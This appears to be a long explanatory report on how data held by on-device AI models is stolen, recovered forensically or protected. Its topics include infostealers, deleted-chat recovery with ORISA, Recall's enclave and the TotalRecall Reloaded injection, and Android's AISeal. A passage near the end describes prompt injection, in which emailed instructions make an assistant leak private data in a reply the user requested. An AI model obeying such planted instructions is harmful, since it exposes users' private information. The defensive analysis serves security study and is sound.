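Most of these files hold credentials, not conversations, and thieves usually steal them for money. They can resell access to a paid AI account or use it at the victim's expense. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) describes a warning from Anthropic about thieves doing this with stolen Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Session cookies can also expose conversations, because a thief signed in as the user can read any chats the service keeps online. Moving chats off the device therefore doesn't protect them from infostealers.

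### What forensic researchers find on the disk

Antivirus data shows which folders criminals target, but not how much of a conversation those folders contain. Forensic researchers can measure that by installing an app on a clean machine, holding a known conversation and then searching the disk for it.

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested three programs for running models locally, each on Windows 11 and on Ubuntu Linux. On each of the six virtual machines he ran a script of ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched an image of its disk. The results depended on the program:

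- **LM Studio**, a desktop chat app, had saved every prompt and response on both systems, along with the time and the model's name.
- **Ollama**, which mainly serves models to other apps, had saved every prompt typed into its own command line, but none of the responses. The file didn't include prompts that arrived from other apps.
- **llama.cpp** had no chat log. If the user included a prompt in the command that started the program, the system's command history usually kept it. If the user typed prompts after the program had started, Murtuza recovered none of them from the disk.

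The test used only ten prompts, but a larger one would probably give the same result, since LM Studio saves chats so that users can reopen them. It also keeps copies of attached documents and a cache of text extracted from them. A thief who copied LM Studio's folder could get a contract or medical letter as well as the conversation about it.

Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, covered more apps on one system. They tested Ollama, LM Studio, Chatbox, Msty, Jan and GPT4All on Windows 11, and performed each type of action at least 50 times per app, in varying order. They then built a tool, LangurTrace, that finds and reads the files automatically. It recovered every record that the user had not deleted. (It also recovered some of the deleted ones.)

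The two studies disagree about how useful Ollama's command history is as evidence. Murtuza gives it the top score, but Jeong and colleagues consider it of limited use because most people use Ollama through another app, which keeps the conversation in its own files. Those files would usually be more useful to a thief, too.

Several of these apps keep conversations and credentials together. Chatbox stores chats in the same settings file as the user's API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an online service. Msty keeps both in one database. Jan's activity log was so detailed that it contained conversations and a readable ChatGPT key. GPT4All stores the full contents of uploaded files in the chat file.

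Local storage also matters to people who use these apps with a cloud model. Many cloud services don't carry over earlier messages from one API request to the next, so the app saves the conversation on the computer and resends it with each new request. Jeong and colleagues point out that the local copy may then be the only lasting one.

### The Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Researchers had much more difficulty getting data from phones. *Seeing the Evidence*, by Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili, examines Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which send photos, videos and records of AI use to a companion app. The researchers paired first-generation glasses with an Android tablet, took photos, asked the assistant questions and tried to copy the app's data after each set of actions.

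Android's standard backup command produced a 47-byte file containing only headers, because Meta has turned off backups for the app. Without special access, the researchers could copy photos and videos from shared storage, but the Android sandbox worked as intended and kept them from copying AI conversations, account details or device identifiers.

With root access, they could read almost everything in the app's files, including the assistant's responses, the glasses' serial number, contacts from linked accounts and GPS coordinates for videos, though not for photos. One database had "redacted" in place of the user's spoken questions, but a cache elsewhere in the app contained questions in plain text. The app's folder also held five small AI models for tasks such as face detection, so root access exposed Meta's weights for those models too.

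The researchers ran the full procedure once, on one tablet, and didn't examine the memory chip inside the glasses. Their results apply to an attacker who already has root access. Root access is hard to get on someone else's phone because the usual way of rooting an Android device erases the user's data first.

### Credentials in configuration files

An agent that can file a bug report or search a company database needs a password or key for each service. Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. In April 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits found that many MCP tools, including official connectors for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, stored long-term API keys in plain text (*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*).

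Any account on a Mac could read the settings file where Claude Desktop stored these keys, as well as the conversation logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf. The logs can also contain keys, because users sometimes paste them into a chat.

A developer could fix the permissions by making each file readable only by its owner. This would protect the keys from other users of the same computer, but not from an infostealer running as the owner. Trail of Bits therefore recommends moving the keys out of plain text files.

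On some computers, a connector for the design tool Figma saved its key in a file that other accounts on the machine could change as well as read. An attacker could replace the user's key with one for the attacker's own Figma account, and the user would then save confidential designs there without noticing.

### What would have stopped these thefts

Full-disk encryption would not have protected the OpenClaw files, because the operating system decrypts them for any program running under the user's login. It checks whether the user has permission to read MEMORY.md but does not check which program is reading it. Rubín notes that encryption by the app itself may not help either if the app unlocks the data for any process running as the user.

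**App sandboxing** does distinguish between programs. If OpenAI had sandboxed its Mac app, ChatGPTStealer would have needed the user's permission to read the chats. On Android, similar sandboxing kept Panta and colleagues out until they had root access. Traditional Windows and Linux programs usually run without a sandbox.

Even on a Mac, sandboxing doesn't stop a program that the user has allowed to read other apps' data. The Apple Messages plugin, for example, requires Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that grants this permission. Infostealers often trick users into approving such requests, and people used to granting their assistants broad access may be more likely to agree. A sandbox also can't protect an agent's files from code that runs inside the agent. The Hacker News describes criminals using fake OpenClaw skills, which are add-ons for the agent, to lure people into installing malware.

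**Operating-system key stores**, such as the macOS keychain, encrypt passwords and tokens and control how programs access them. Trail of Bits and Rubín recommend them over plain files. A key store would have protected OpenClaw's gateway token from malware that only copies files by name. More advanced malware may be able to request the secret from the key store, particularly on Windows, where programs running as the same user can often retrieve each other's credentials. Hudson Rock notes that infostealers already have modules for decrypting data from Chrome, which uses the system's key store to protect its cookies.

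The thief could not have copied the private key in device.json if the agent had created it inside a TPM or Secure Enclave, although malware running on the victim's computer might still have used it. An app can also encrypt a whole chat log under such a key, as Windows does for Recall, but it must still decide which programs may request decryption.

**Short-lived login tokens** limit how long a thief can use them. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a study by Okta, a vendor of login systems, of 7 GB of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, which appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta found 44,791 login tokens of one common type, of which 555 were probably for AI services, and 2,937 of an encrypted type, mostly from OpenAI. Encryption hides a token's contents, but a thief can still use the token to log in without a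 password or second factor.

About 4% of these tokens (1,843) were still valid on the day of the release. The rest had expired and were useless to people who downloaded the collection, but the original thieves may have been able to use them earlier. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services, which typically stay valid until someone cancels them.

A service can go further by tying a session to one device, so that a thief who copies the cookie to another machine can't use it there. Chrome now supports this with Device Bound Session Credentials, which use a key on the user's computer to prove that the session hasn't moved.

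Neither expiry nor device binding protects the conversations themselves. A victim can cancel a stolen token from another computer but can't take back a copied memory file, and a diagnosis recorded in it stays sensitive. Rubín therefore advises developers to reduce the amount of sensitive data kept on the device and to let users easily control how long their history is kept.

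## Does deleting a conversation remove it from the device?

Deleting a conversation removes it from the app's screen, but parts of it can remain in the phone's memory, in other files, and in data that an AI model computed from it. The most detailed evidence about what remains in memory comes from ORISA, a forensic tool that Xu and colleagues built to recover deleted chats from local AI apps.

### Why a deleted chat stays in memory

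Xu and colleagues first found data left over from a deleted conversation in Iris, the app that keeps no chat log on disk. Its new-chat button discards the current conversation, and users can't recover it in the app. The researchers held a five-turn conversation, pressed the button and copied the app's memory. The KV cache, which holds the model's keys and values for each token, was still there, unchanged.

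A program finds its data through pointers, which are addresses in memory. When Iris deletes a conversation, it drops the pointer to the cache and treats the space as free. It doesn't fill the space with zeros, because the next conversation will write over it. Until then, the old contents remain in memory. The same is true of the token buffer, which holds the text of the chat as numbers.

Some text can remain in memory after the model stops using it. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the engine stops tracking the oldest tokens, except for any instructions the app has marked as permanent. But the app usually has more memory than the window requires, so the old entries can remain outside the active part until something overwrites them.

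### How ORISA restores a conversation

ORISA works from copies of the app's memory and storage. It first finds the model file, because tokens and cache entries can be interpreted only with the exact model that produced them. It identifies the right file from details left in memory, such as the number of layers.

The token buffer is recognisable even without its pointer because it is a run of whole numbers that all fall within the model's vocabulary, each with a position in the conversation. Decoding it reveals the user's prompts, the model's answers and any hidden instructions from the app. In ChatterUI, one of the apps tested, ORISA recovered the description of a custom character that the researchers had written.

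The model's architecture determines the cache's size and layout, so ORISA can search for the cache too. It matches cache entries to tokens by their positions and continues past the edge of the old context window for as long as they match. It then loads the recovered cache into a new session on a computer, with a larger window, so that the model treats text from outside the old window as current. An investigator can then question the model as if the user had never deleted the chat.

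The tokens matter more to the user's privacy than the cache, since anyone who has the tokens can read the conversation. Running them through the model again would also rebuild much of the cache. If the earliest tokens are gone, later entries in the original cache may still contain information about them, because after the first layer a token's keys and values depend partly on the tokens before it. Xu and colleagues don't compare a restored cache with a rebuilt one, so it isn't clear how much information the original adds.

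### Sixty deleted sessions

The main experiment used ten Android apps on a rooted Pixel 6. In each app the researchers ran three small models (versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) with context windows of 256 and 512 tokens, for a total of 60 sessions. They fed each session invented project notes, such as a codename or a contact's email address, that no model could have learned in training. Once a session had passed 1,024 tokens, they deleted the conversation in the app and copied the memory.

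ORISA recovered every token and cache value inside the active window. Beyond the window, it recovered an average of 38.02% of the tokens and 32.60% of the cache values. (The paper's abstract gives these averages as 32.60% and 38.59%, but in the detailed results 38.59% is the cache figure for a single app, PocketPal.) Overall, ORISA recovered about 617 of the 1,056 tokens in an average session.

The average combines very different results for the two window sizes. ORISA recovered about 20% of the tokens beyond a 256-token window and about 56% of those beyond a 512-token window. Xu and colleagues attribute the better recovery of cache values to the larger buffer that comes with a larger window. A larger window also leaves less text outside it to recover.

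Next, the researchers asked each restored model to list the project notes. They had entered an average of 94 facts per session, of which 27 were still in the context window when they deleted the chat. The restored models listed an average of 46, about half of what the researchers had entered but more than the original session could still use. The paper reports ORISA's recovery as 169.6% of the original session's knowledge, which counts only the facts still in the window.

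A further test checked whether a restored model behaves like the original. In each of 30 sessions, with a window large enough to hold everything, the researchers asked both versions the same 15 questions, 450 in total. Two-thirds of the questions concerned facts from the chat. The rest concerned things nobody had mentioned, and the model was supposed to answer these with "Not in prior messages".

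| | Original sessions | Restored sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a fact correctly | 291 of 300 | 291 of 300 |
| Failed to recall a fact | 9 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Correctly said that the chat didn't contain the answer | 124 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Invented an answer | 26 of 150 | 26 of 150 |

The two versions match because ORISA also restores the state of the random-number generator that the model uses to pick its words. Xu and colleagues conclude that investigators can treat the restored model's answers as credible evidence. That conclusion is too strong if the question is what the suspect said. The match shows that the restored session is a faithful copy, but the original model made up answers to about one in six of the questions about things it had never been told. When asked for a client's passphrase, Llama 3.2 in Iris gave "DEBUG-ON-2025", which appeared nowhere in the chat. An investigator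 would do better to rely on the recovered text and use the model's answers only as leads to check against it. Xu and colleagues also warn that an investigator's questions can influence later answers, and suggest going back to the recovered state when that happens.

### When the recovery works

An investigator can recover deleted chats only if the app is still running when they seize the phone and they can copy its memory. The researchers used root access to copy the memory. Police would more likely use commercial forensic tools and undisclosed software flaws. Keverenge (2026) adds in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* that the research doesn't show that anyone can recover chats with cloud services this way.

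Recovery was also easier because the researchers copied the memory after deleting the chat but before starting another. A new conversation gradually overwrites the old one, so someone who deletes a chat about a medical test and then spends an hour discussing recipes may leave much less of it behind. The experiment didn't measure how quickly the old chat is overwritten.

The windows were also small, holding roughly 200 and 400 words, while many local assistants can handle thousands. Larger windows probably make the result worse for users with short chats, because a chat that never outgrows its window belongs to the part that ORISA recovered completely. For long chats, the 38% figure is a poor guide because it changed so much between two small windows.

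The problem also occurs outside llama.cpp, the engine that all ten apps use. Xu and colleagues adapted ORISA to an app built on another engine, mllm, and again recovered part of the text beyond the window. The restored session yielded 26 facts, compared with 18 in the original window.

### What the delete button leaves in storage

Deleting a chat in the app doesn't always remove it from disk, although Xu and colleagues assume that it does and that memory is then the only source of the chat. LangurTrace, the tool for reading chat files on Windows, recovered some deleted records, and the companion app for Meta's Ray-Ban glasses kept even more.

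Panta and colleagues tried each of the app's deletion options and checked what was left in its private files. The table shows three kinds of data from conversations with the assistant. The interaction log contains the assistant's responses, and the query cache contains the user's questions in plain text.

| User's action | Interaction log | Query cache | Images sent with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
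| Delete Conversation | Remained | Remained | Remained |
| Delete Voice Activity | Remained | Remained | Remained |
| Delete media | Remained | Changed or partly removed | Remained |
| Clear cache | Remained | Changed or partly removed | Removed |
| Log out | Remained | Removed | Remained |
| Uninstall the app | Removed | Removed | Removed |

After a user chose Delete Conversation, someone with root access could still have read both sides of the exchange. A factory reset of the glasses didn't clear the phone either. It left the query cache and changed only part of the interaction log. Only uninstalling the app removed everything on the list, but the glasses' serial number came back when the researchers reinstalled the app and paired the glasses again.

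Some of these options did delete data from Meta's servers. Delete Voice Activity removed the conversation transcripts from the user's cloud archive, but not the local files. Reminders the assistant created remained in the cloud until the user deleted them separately. A user who wanted to remove one exchange would therefore have to know which copies each option deleted.

### Faces that outlive their photos

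Deleting the original data may not delete what a model has computed from it. In *Erased Photos, Surviving Faces*, Park, Park and Kim (2026) studied Samsung's Gallery app, which groups photos by the people in them. For each face, a model on the phone computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar across photos of the same person. The app stores these vectors in a database.

When a user permanently deletes a person's photos, the vectors computed from them can remain. An investigator who has another photo of that person can compute a vector from it and look for a match. Park and colleagues used this method to detect people whose photos had been permanently deleted, and it succeeded 95.67% of the time, almost exactly the rate for people still in the gallery. The method can reveal that the phone once held pictures of a particular person, which might be enough to expose a journalist's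 source, but it doesn't recover the pictures themselves.

Deleted vectors disappear only as the app reuses their space, which it does from the lowest free slot first. About 90% of them remained after 83 new faces were registered, and half remained after 385. If someone rarely photographs new people, the old vectors could therefore stay on their phone for a long time. Clearing the app's data doesn't solve the problem, because the phone automatically restores the person data from a second copy in a protected system database.

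A local assistant's search index could have the same flaw. If the assistant deletes a message but keeps its embedding, someone could test a guess about the message by embedding the guess and comparing the two embeddings.

### Four ways to make deletion work

Xu and colleagues didn't test any defence against ORISA, so the case for each has to rest on how the recovery works.

The most direct fix is for the app to overwrite the token buffer and cache when the user deletes a chat. If a phone can write 20 GB a second to memory, wiping the 19.48 MB cache from the Iris test would take about a millisecond, and wiping the 4.5 GiB cache of a 32,768-token conversation would take about a quarter of a second. The app must wipe the whole buffer, because the forgotten text lies outside the active window. It must also wipe other copies, such as the text it was showing on the screen. Even a correctly written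 wipe can still fail. The compiler, which turns source code into machine code, may remove the instruction to write zeros because the app never reads them.

Ending the app's process would defeat ORISA as tested. The operating system takes back the memory and clears it before giving it to another app, so an ordinary malicious app can't read what was there. It may not clear the memory immediately, though, so an attacker who could copy all of the phone's physical memory might still find fragments. A large cache would be hard to piece together, but the system hands out memory in 4 KB pages, and a single page can hold about a thousand tokens at four bytes each. Swiping an app away doesn't always end its process. Android's Force stop is more reliable, and restarting the phone also locks its storage until someone enters the passcode.

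Encrypting the cache in memory is less useful while the chat is open, because an attacker who copies the app's memory also gets the key. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about apps that disguise their data, which must still keep whatever they need to continue the conversation. Decryption can also slow replies, because a model with ordinary attention reads its whole cache for every new token. At 5 GB a second, decrypting a 4.5 GiB cache would add about a second per token, while a 20 MB cache would add only about 4 milliseconds. Encryption is more useful after deletion, when destroying one small key would make the whole cache unreadable, including any part that the device had moved to flash. The app would still have to wipe the decrypted pieces it had been working on.

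An assistant could encrypt each conversation with its own key and destroy that key when the user deletes the conversation. This would make the file on disk and any old copies of it unreadable, but it wouldn't affect a chat already open in memory. It would work only if the same key covered everything made from the conversation, which in the glasses app would have meant the interaction log, the query cache and the images. Memory files make deletion harder. If a user mentions a diagnosis in three chats and deletes one, the assistant has to decide whether to forget the diagnosis too.

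Of these, I would expect overwriting to do the most for the least effort in memory, combined with separate keys for conversations on disk.

### Who wants deleted conversations back

Police have a reason to want such tools because a local model may leave evidence only on the device, whereas investigators can ask a cloud chatbot's provider for its logs. Xu and colleagues describe a suspect who plans a crime using a model with its safety limits removed, then deletes the chat. The suspect's questions and the model's advice could both matter in court.

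Panta and colleagues class deletion as an anti-forensic action but note that people also delete data to protect their privacy, and most people who delete a chat aren't hiding a crime. Anyone who gets the same access as an investigator can recover the data that deletion leaves behind. As one example of phone-unlocking tools in use, Xu and colleagues cite a news report about a journalist whose phone had spyware on it after someone unlocked it with a tool from Cellebrite, a forensics company.

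Users who use a separate wiping app may draw attention to themselves. Satter, Panta and colleagues (2026) found that such apps can leave evidence of their own use, including the deletion method and the files targeted. *Analysis of digital forensics artifacts based on deletion methods*, which examines three wiping apps, notes that others may see complete deletion as an attempt to defeat an investigation, even though it protects personal information. An assistant that wiped its own buffers after every deletion would avoid this problem, because the wipe would look the same on every user's phone.

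## Can an assistant's records stay sealed if the operating system is compromised?

Deleting a conversation protects only data the user no longer wants, but an assistant also keeps records it still needs. Researchers with root access could read these records in both the local chat apps and the companion app for Meta's glasses. Microsoft, Google and Samsung have built compartments for such data, areas of a device with their own keys and access rules. The strongest kind blocks access even by the operating system's kernel, so it can protect stored records from an attacker who controls everything else on the device. It still has to release answers to the user, however, and the best-known attack on one of these designs collects the data as it is released.

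### Recall before its redesign

Microsoft's Recall feature, revealed in mid-May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds and extracts the text to build a searchable history of the screen. Within weeks, security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that copied and displayed everything Recall had saved. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," Hagenah said in *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall*, a June 2024 Wired report.

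Recall's stored screenshots could expose what a user had viewed before malware infected the computer, whereas malware that takes its own screenshots can capture only what appears afterward. At one screenshot every five seconds, Recall could produce up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Those saved over several weeks could include a bank statement that the user closed long before the infection.

Microsoft responded in June by encrypting the search index. It also promised, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, that Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in with Windows Hello. It put the launch on hold the same month and released a redesigned Recall in April 2025, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

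### The enclave

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, which relies on virtualisation-based security (VBS). A hypervisor runs beneath Windows and divides the computer's memory into an ordinary part, where Windows runs, and a protected part. The hypervisor blocks Windows from reading the protected part, even if the request comes from the kernel or an administrator. A VBS enclave is a piece of a program that runs in the protected part.

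Recall uses its enclave as follows:

1. A background process, the Snapshot Service, saves a screenshot, which Recall encrypts with AES-256-GCM under a key of its own.
2. Recall turns the text and images into vectors for its search index and encrypts those too.
3. When the user opens Recall, Windows Hello checks the user's face or fingerprint.
4. The enclave decrypts what it needs and runs the search.
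5. The results leave the enclave, and a process called AIXHost.exe draws them on the screen as a timeline.

Because Recall's keys depend on the TPM and Windows Hello, neither another user of the laptop nor a thief with a copy of the disk can decrypt the snapshots. The user's authorisation expires after a time, and Recall limits how fast a program can send queries. Like antivirus software, the Snapshot Service runs as a protected process, so Windows stops ordinary programs from reading or changing its memory.

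The timeline has none of this. It is an ordinary window, and Microsoft's own description of the architecture classes Recall's user interface as untrusted.

### TotalRecall Reloaded

In 2026, Hagenah released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. It attacks AIXHost.exe rather than the encryption, which Hagenah considers sound, or the enclave, which Hagenah calls "rock solid".

That process runs with the user's ordinary rights. According to Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws*, it isn't a protected process, has no AppContainer (the Windows sandbox for apps) and doesn't check the code it loads. Any program running as the same user can therefore insert code into it. TotalRecall Reloaded does this, then waits for the user to open Recall and pass the Windows Hello check. The inserted code then requests data through Recall's normal interfaces,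 and the enclave decrypts it as it would for the timeline. TechSpot notes that the tool needs neither administrator rights nor a kernel flaw.

Hagenah argues that Windows Recall is strongly protected in one place and weakly protected right beside it. The tool's documentation says "the vault door is titanium" but "the wall next to it is drywall". PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes the argument as "the trust boundary ends too early".

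Hagenah sent Microsoft the source code on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour fits Recall's documented security design. In Microsoft's view, the tool crosses no security boundary because it runs as the logged-in user and receives only data that the enclave has released after that user signed in.

Whether this reply is good enough depends on the attacker Recall is supposed to stop, which Microsoft identified in its 2024 document as malware running on the machine. The design protects the keys and stored files as Microsoft promised, since Hagenah took no keys and read nothing inside the enclave. But Microsoft also wrote that the time limit on authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with the user's sign-in, and TotalRecall Reloaded rides along in exactly this way.

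Even if Microsoft meant only to restrict attacks, not prevent them, a time limit is useful only if malware can't take much before it runs out. iTnews reports that the tool can extract the full contents of the database, and the text in it isn't large. If each of 5,760 daily snapshots contained 2,000 characters, 60 working days would produce about 700 MB of text, which a program reading 5 MB a second would copy in under two and a half minutes. Recall's limit on queries might slow this down, but a limit loose enough for someone to scroll through months of screenshots also lets malware make many queries.

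Some of Hagenah's other findings are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's reply, although they expose much less data. The tool can retrieve the latest cached snapshot and some metadata without a sign-in or any other authorisation from the user, whereas Microsoft wrote that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates with Windows Hello. A program with ordinary rights can also delete Recall's data without the user's authorisation, which could hinder a forensic investigation.

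The redesign still made theft considerably harder. The table shows what malware running as the user could get from each version.

| Situation | Recall in May 2024 | Recall since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware copies Recall's files and leaves | Everything | Encrypted files |
| Malware runs while the user isn't signed in to Recall | Everything | The latest cached snapshot and some metadata |
| Malware is already waiting when the user signs in to Recall | Everything | Everything, by Hagenah's method |

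Most infostealers behave as described in the first row. The one that took a user's OpenClaw files would have got nothing readable from the new Recall. Malware that waits for the user to sign in has no sign-in to exploit if the user never opens the timeline.

Microsoft could probably block Hagenah's method by making AIXHost.exe a protected process, like the Snapshot Service. Malware could still take screenshots of the timeline as the user scrolled, but it would get only what the user viewed, not the whole archive. This change wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the Windows kernel, who could turn off the protection and read whatever the enclave sent to AIXHost.exe.

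### Android's protected virtual machine

Google's equivalent is AISeal, which Ang and Jiang (2026) introduced on 7 October in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. It is a vault for the personal data that assistants use, such as a graph linking the user's emails, messages and calendar events. Google designed it to protect this data even if an attacker has fully compromised Android.

An attacker who controls the operating system is a realistic threat. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) showed that an ordinary app could gain root access on recent flagship phones from Samsung, Oppo, OnePlus and Realme and on many Xiaomi models. Every bug Maar used was in code that the phone makers had added to Android, so a flawless Linux kernel would not have protected these phones.

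AISeal keeps its data in a protected virtual machine, whose memory even the host operating system cannot access. Arm processors have four privilege levels, according to the Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture*. Apps run at level 0 and Android's Linux kernel runs at level 1. The hypervisor, pKVM, runs at level 2 and can override the kernel.

pKVM keeps Android's kernel out of a protected virtual machine's memory by controlling how the processor finds data. When a program reads from an address, the processor translates the address twice. The kernel's tables convert it to what the kernel treats as a physical address, and pKVM's tables convert that to the real one. pKVM records the owner of each page of memory. If a page belongs to the protected machine, pKVM leaves it out of the tables it keeps for Android, so no address the kernel uses can reach it. The same rule covers components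 that read memory without going through the processor, such as a network chip, but only if the chip maker has met Google's requirements.

Running the assistant in a protected virtual machine would have stopped the researchers who recovered deleted chats from the memory of Android apps, because root access to Android doesn't allow them to read the virtual machine's memory. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, also wipes each page before returning it to Android, so Android can't recover a closed session from reused memory.

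All of this depends on pKVM having no serious bugs. Android Open Source Project's *Security* puts its privileged part at roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the Linux kernel. Google reports that pKVM is the first software of its kind for consumer electronics to achieve SESIP Level 5, a security certification. A description quoted by SecurityWeek defines the level as resistance to highly skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate covers the hypervisor but not the databases and agents that AISeal runs on top of it, where a bug could also expose the user's data.

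The protected machine stores its data encrypted on Android's disk so that it persists when the phone is off. The first time the machine starts, it generates a random value and records which software it loaded. At each later start, the phone checks the software again and releases the machine's secrets only if the software matches that record. One of these, the sealing secret, stays the same between restarts, so the machine can derive its storage keys from it. Android can't derive the sealing secret, but it controls the disk and could replace an encrypted block with an older version. The storage has no check against this, so the database would need its own.

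The table separates the guarantees that survive a compromise of Android from those that don't.

| Guarantee | What enforces it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Android can't read the protected machine's memory | pKVM | Yes |
| The machine starts only with approved software | The machine's firmware and operating system | Yes |
| No other machine can derive its secrets | The startup process | Yes |
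| Only one Android service can open a channel to the machine | Android | No |
| Only apps that carry the platform's signature can ask to use protected machines | Android | No |
| The machine gets processor time and memory | Android | No |

Losing the last guarantee is mostly a nuisance, since an attacker learns nothing by shutting the machine down. Losing control of the channel is more serious because Android normally restricts who can connect to the vault, so an attacker who controls Android can open a connection and send requests.

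A phone's owner can replace pKVM itself by unlocking the bootloader, the software that starts the operating system. Android wipes the user's data when the bootloader is unlocked and makes the protected machine's private data unusable. An outside company can check whether a phone's bootloader is unlocked before sending the phone anything secret. The wipe protects a user whose phone has been stolen, while the check is more useful to a developer who wants to keep the weights from the owner.

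### What AISeal does now and what Google plans

Ang and Jiang describe a vault that databases, models and agents can share, but only the database exists so far. AISeal currently uses AppSearch, Android's search library, as its database, and phone makers can substitute their own. Running models inside the vault depends on what Ang and Jiang call "future integrations" with AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano.

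Once the database and the model are both inside the vault, an assistant could summarise the day without exposing any of the underlying messages to Android. It would search the database and run the model within the vault, and controls on outgoing data would let only the final answer through.

That rule can't do much for an assistant that uses Gemini Nano until the model runs in the same protected environment as the database. Even for a two-line summary of ten emails, the database would have to send all ten out to the model. Google isolates AICore from most other apps and gives it no direct internet access, but Android enforces these restrictions, so an attacker who controls Android can bypass them.

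*AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026) found that moving existing AI software into a protected machine also takes work. Android apps typically combine Java code, which handles the interface, with faster native code, which does the AI computation. The native code often uses objects that the Java code created. In TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for running models on phones, about 36% of the native functions do this. If a developer moves only the native code into the protected machine, the objects it needs are left outside.

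AnBridge leaves the objects with Android and lets code inside a virtual machine request individual values as needed. On a Pixel 7 Pro, this added 2–5% to the delay of network operations and 14% to the time to display an image, compared with running without the virtual machine. It also added about 600 lines to the trusted code. These figures measure the overhead of communication between the virtual machine and Android, not how fast a language model would run inside the virtual machine.

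Farina and colleagues argue that the Java objects need no protection because the AI code only reads, returns or updates them. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to hide the weights, but less suitable for the user, because the unprotected objects may include the question and the answer.

### Samsung and Apple

Samsung's Personal Data Engine, which came out with the Galaxy S25, learns a user's routines and preferences for features such as a daily briefing. Samsung protects this data with Knox Enhanced Encrypted Protection (KEEP), available on phones and tablets with One UI 8 or later. Samsung (2025) describes KEEP as separate encrypted storage for each app, so one app can't read another's data. Knox Vault, Samsung's isolated security hardware, adds further protection.

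Samsung makes a narrower promise than Google. It says Knox Vault protects passwords, PINs and biometrics even if the main operating system is compromised, but it makes no such claim for the Personal Data Engine's records. Samsung's *Your Privacy, Secured* (2025) compares KEEP to a private suite inside a house, with its own entrance but under the same roof as the other rooms. The comparison suggests that an attacker who controls the operating system might be able to reach the records, since the engine has to decrypt a user's routines to use them and Samsung doesn't say that this happens in isolation from Android. Another Samsung protection signs a phone out of its Samsung account when it detects tampering, which cuts the attacker off from cloud services but leaves the records on the phone.

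Samsung also says that turning off Personal Data Intelligence, the setting that controls the engine, deletes the analysed data. This claim is worth testing, because Samsung's Gallery app restored its face data from a second copy after researchers had cleared it.

Apple's new Siri searches an index of the user's personal data. Sullivan explains that Apple's System Orchestrator software combines the results with what is on the screen and can carry out actions in apps. According to iClarified's *Apple Introduces Siri AI With Personal Context and Onscreen Awareness* (2026), Apple says the index works on the device. Requests that need a larger model go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which Apple says use the data only to answer the request and don't keep it.

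These promises cover where data goes, not whether it would stay secret if an attacker controlled the iPhone's operating system. Pixel Envy's *Ambiguity and Trust in Apple Intelligence* quotes a notice in which Apple says that the personal information Siri uses is encrypted and stays up to date across all the devices on the user's account. If the same records are available on a phone and an old laptop, an attacker can attack whichever device is easier to compromise.

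Apple limits what Siri tells other apps. Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS* gives the example of a user asking Siri to pay "my mother" ten dollars with a payment app. If the user has given the app access to contacts, Siri tells the app who the mother is. Otherwise the app receives only the words "my mother". An app therefore can't use Siri to get data it lacks permission to see, but an attacker who controlled iOS itself wouldn't need to go through an app.

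### When the compromised system asks the questions

To be useful, a compartment has to send its answers to a screen, a speaker or another app, all of which the ordinary operating system usually controls. An attacker who has taken over that system can read every answer the user requests. The attacker can also send their own questions, which the compartment may be unable to distinguish from the user's. Farina and colleagues' threat model does not cover hostile requests from the host.

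One defence is to require proof that the user is present. Recall does this with Windows Hello, but a fingerprint shows only that someone approved something. If a user asks when their next dentist appointment is and touches the sensor, a compromised system could attach that approval to a different question, such as a request for every message about money. To prevent this, the compartment would need to display the question it had received, on a part of the screen that the operating system couldn't alter, before accepting the fingerprint. Users would also have to read the displayed question, which they may not do for something they ask 20 times a day.

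The compartment can also limit how much it releases. Suppose it holds 100,000 messages of 100 characters each, or 10 million characters in total, and gives at most 20 answers an hour of up to 500 characters each:

20 × 500 = 10,000 characters an hour

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks

Limiting how much text the compartment releases would slow down an attacker who wanted the whole archive. But the model inside can summarise, so the attacker could ask for the user's medical history in 500 characters and get the most sensitive details in a single answer. The better the assistant is at picking out important information, the less protection the limit gives. Recall has a simpler interface, and someone who steals its screenshots still has to search through them.

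Ang and Jiang write that AISeal's outgoing controls should allow only the "final, intended answer" to leave. Software can check an answer's length, format and destination. To check whether the user intended it, software in the vault would have to rely on the user's question, which arrived through Android.

Even if the phone's operating system is intact, a stranger can influence the answer by emailing instructions that the assistant obeys. Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison, who uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A vault that denies its agent a direct internet connection removes the most obvious way out. But if the user asks the assistant to reply to the stranger's email, the reply is the intended answer, so the controls would let it through with the user's private details in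 it.

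## How are weights protected in shipped apps, and is it worth doing?

Developers who want to hide a model's weights from the phone's owner have several measures to choose from, and many use none of them.

### From a plain file to a key from a server

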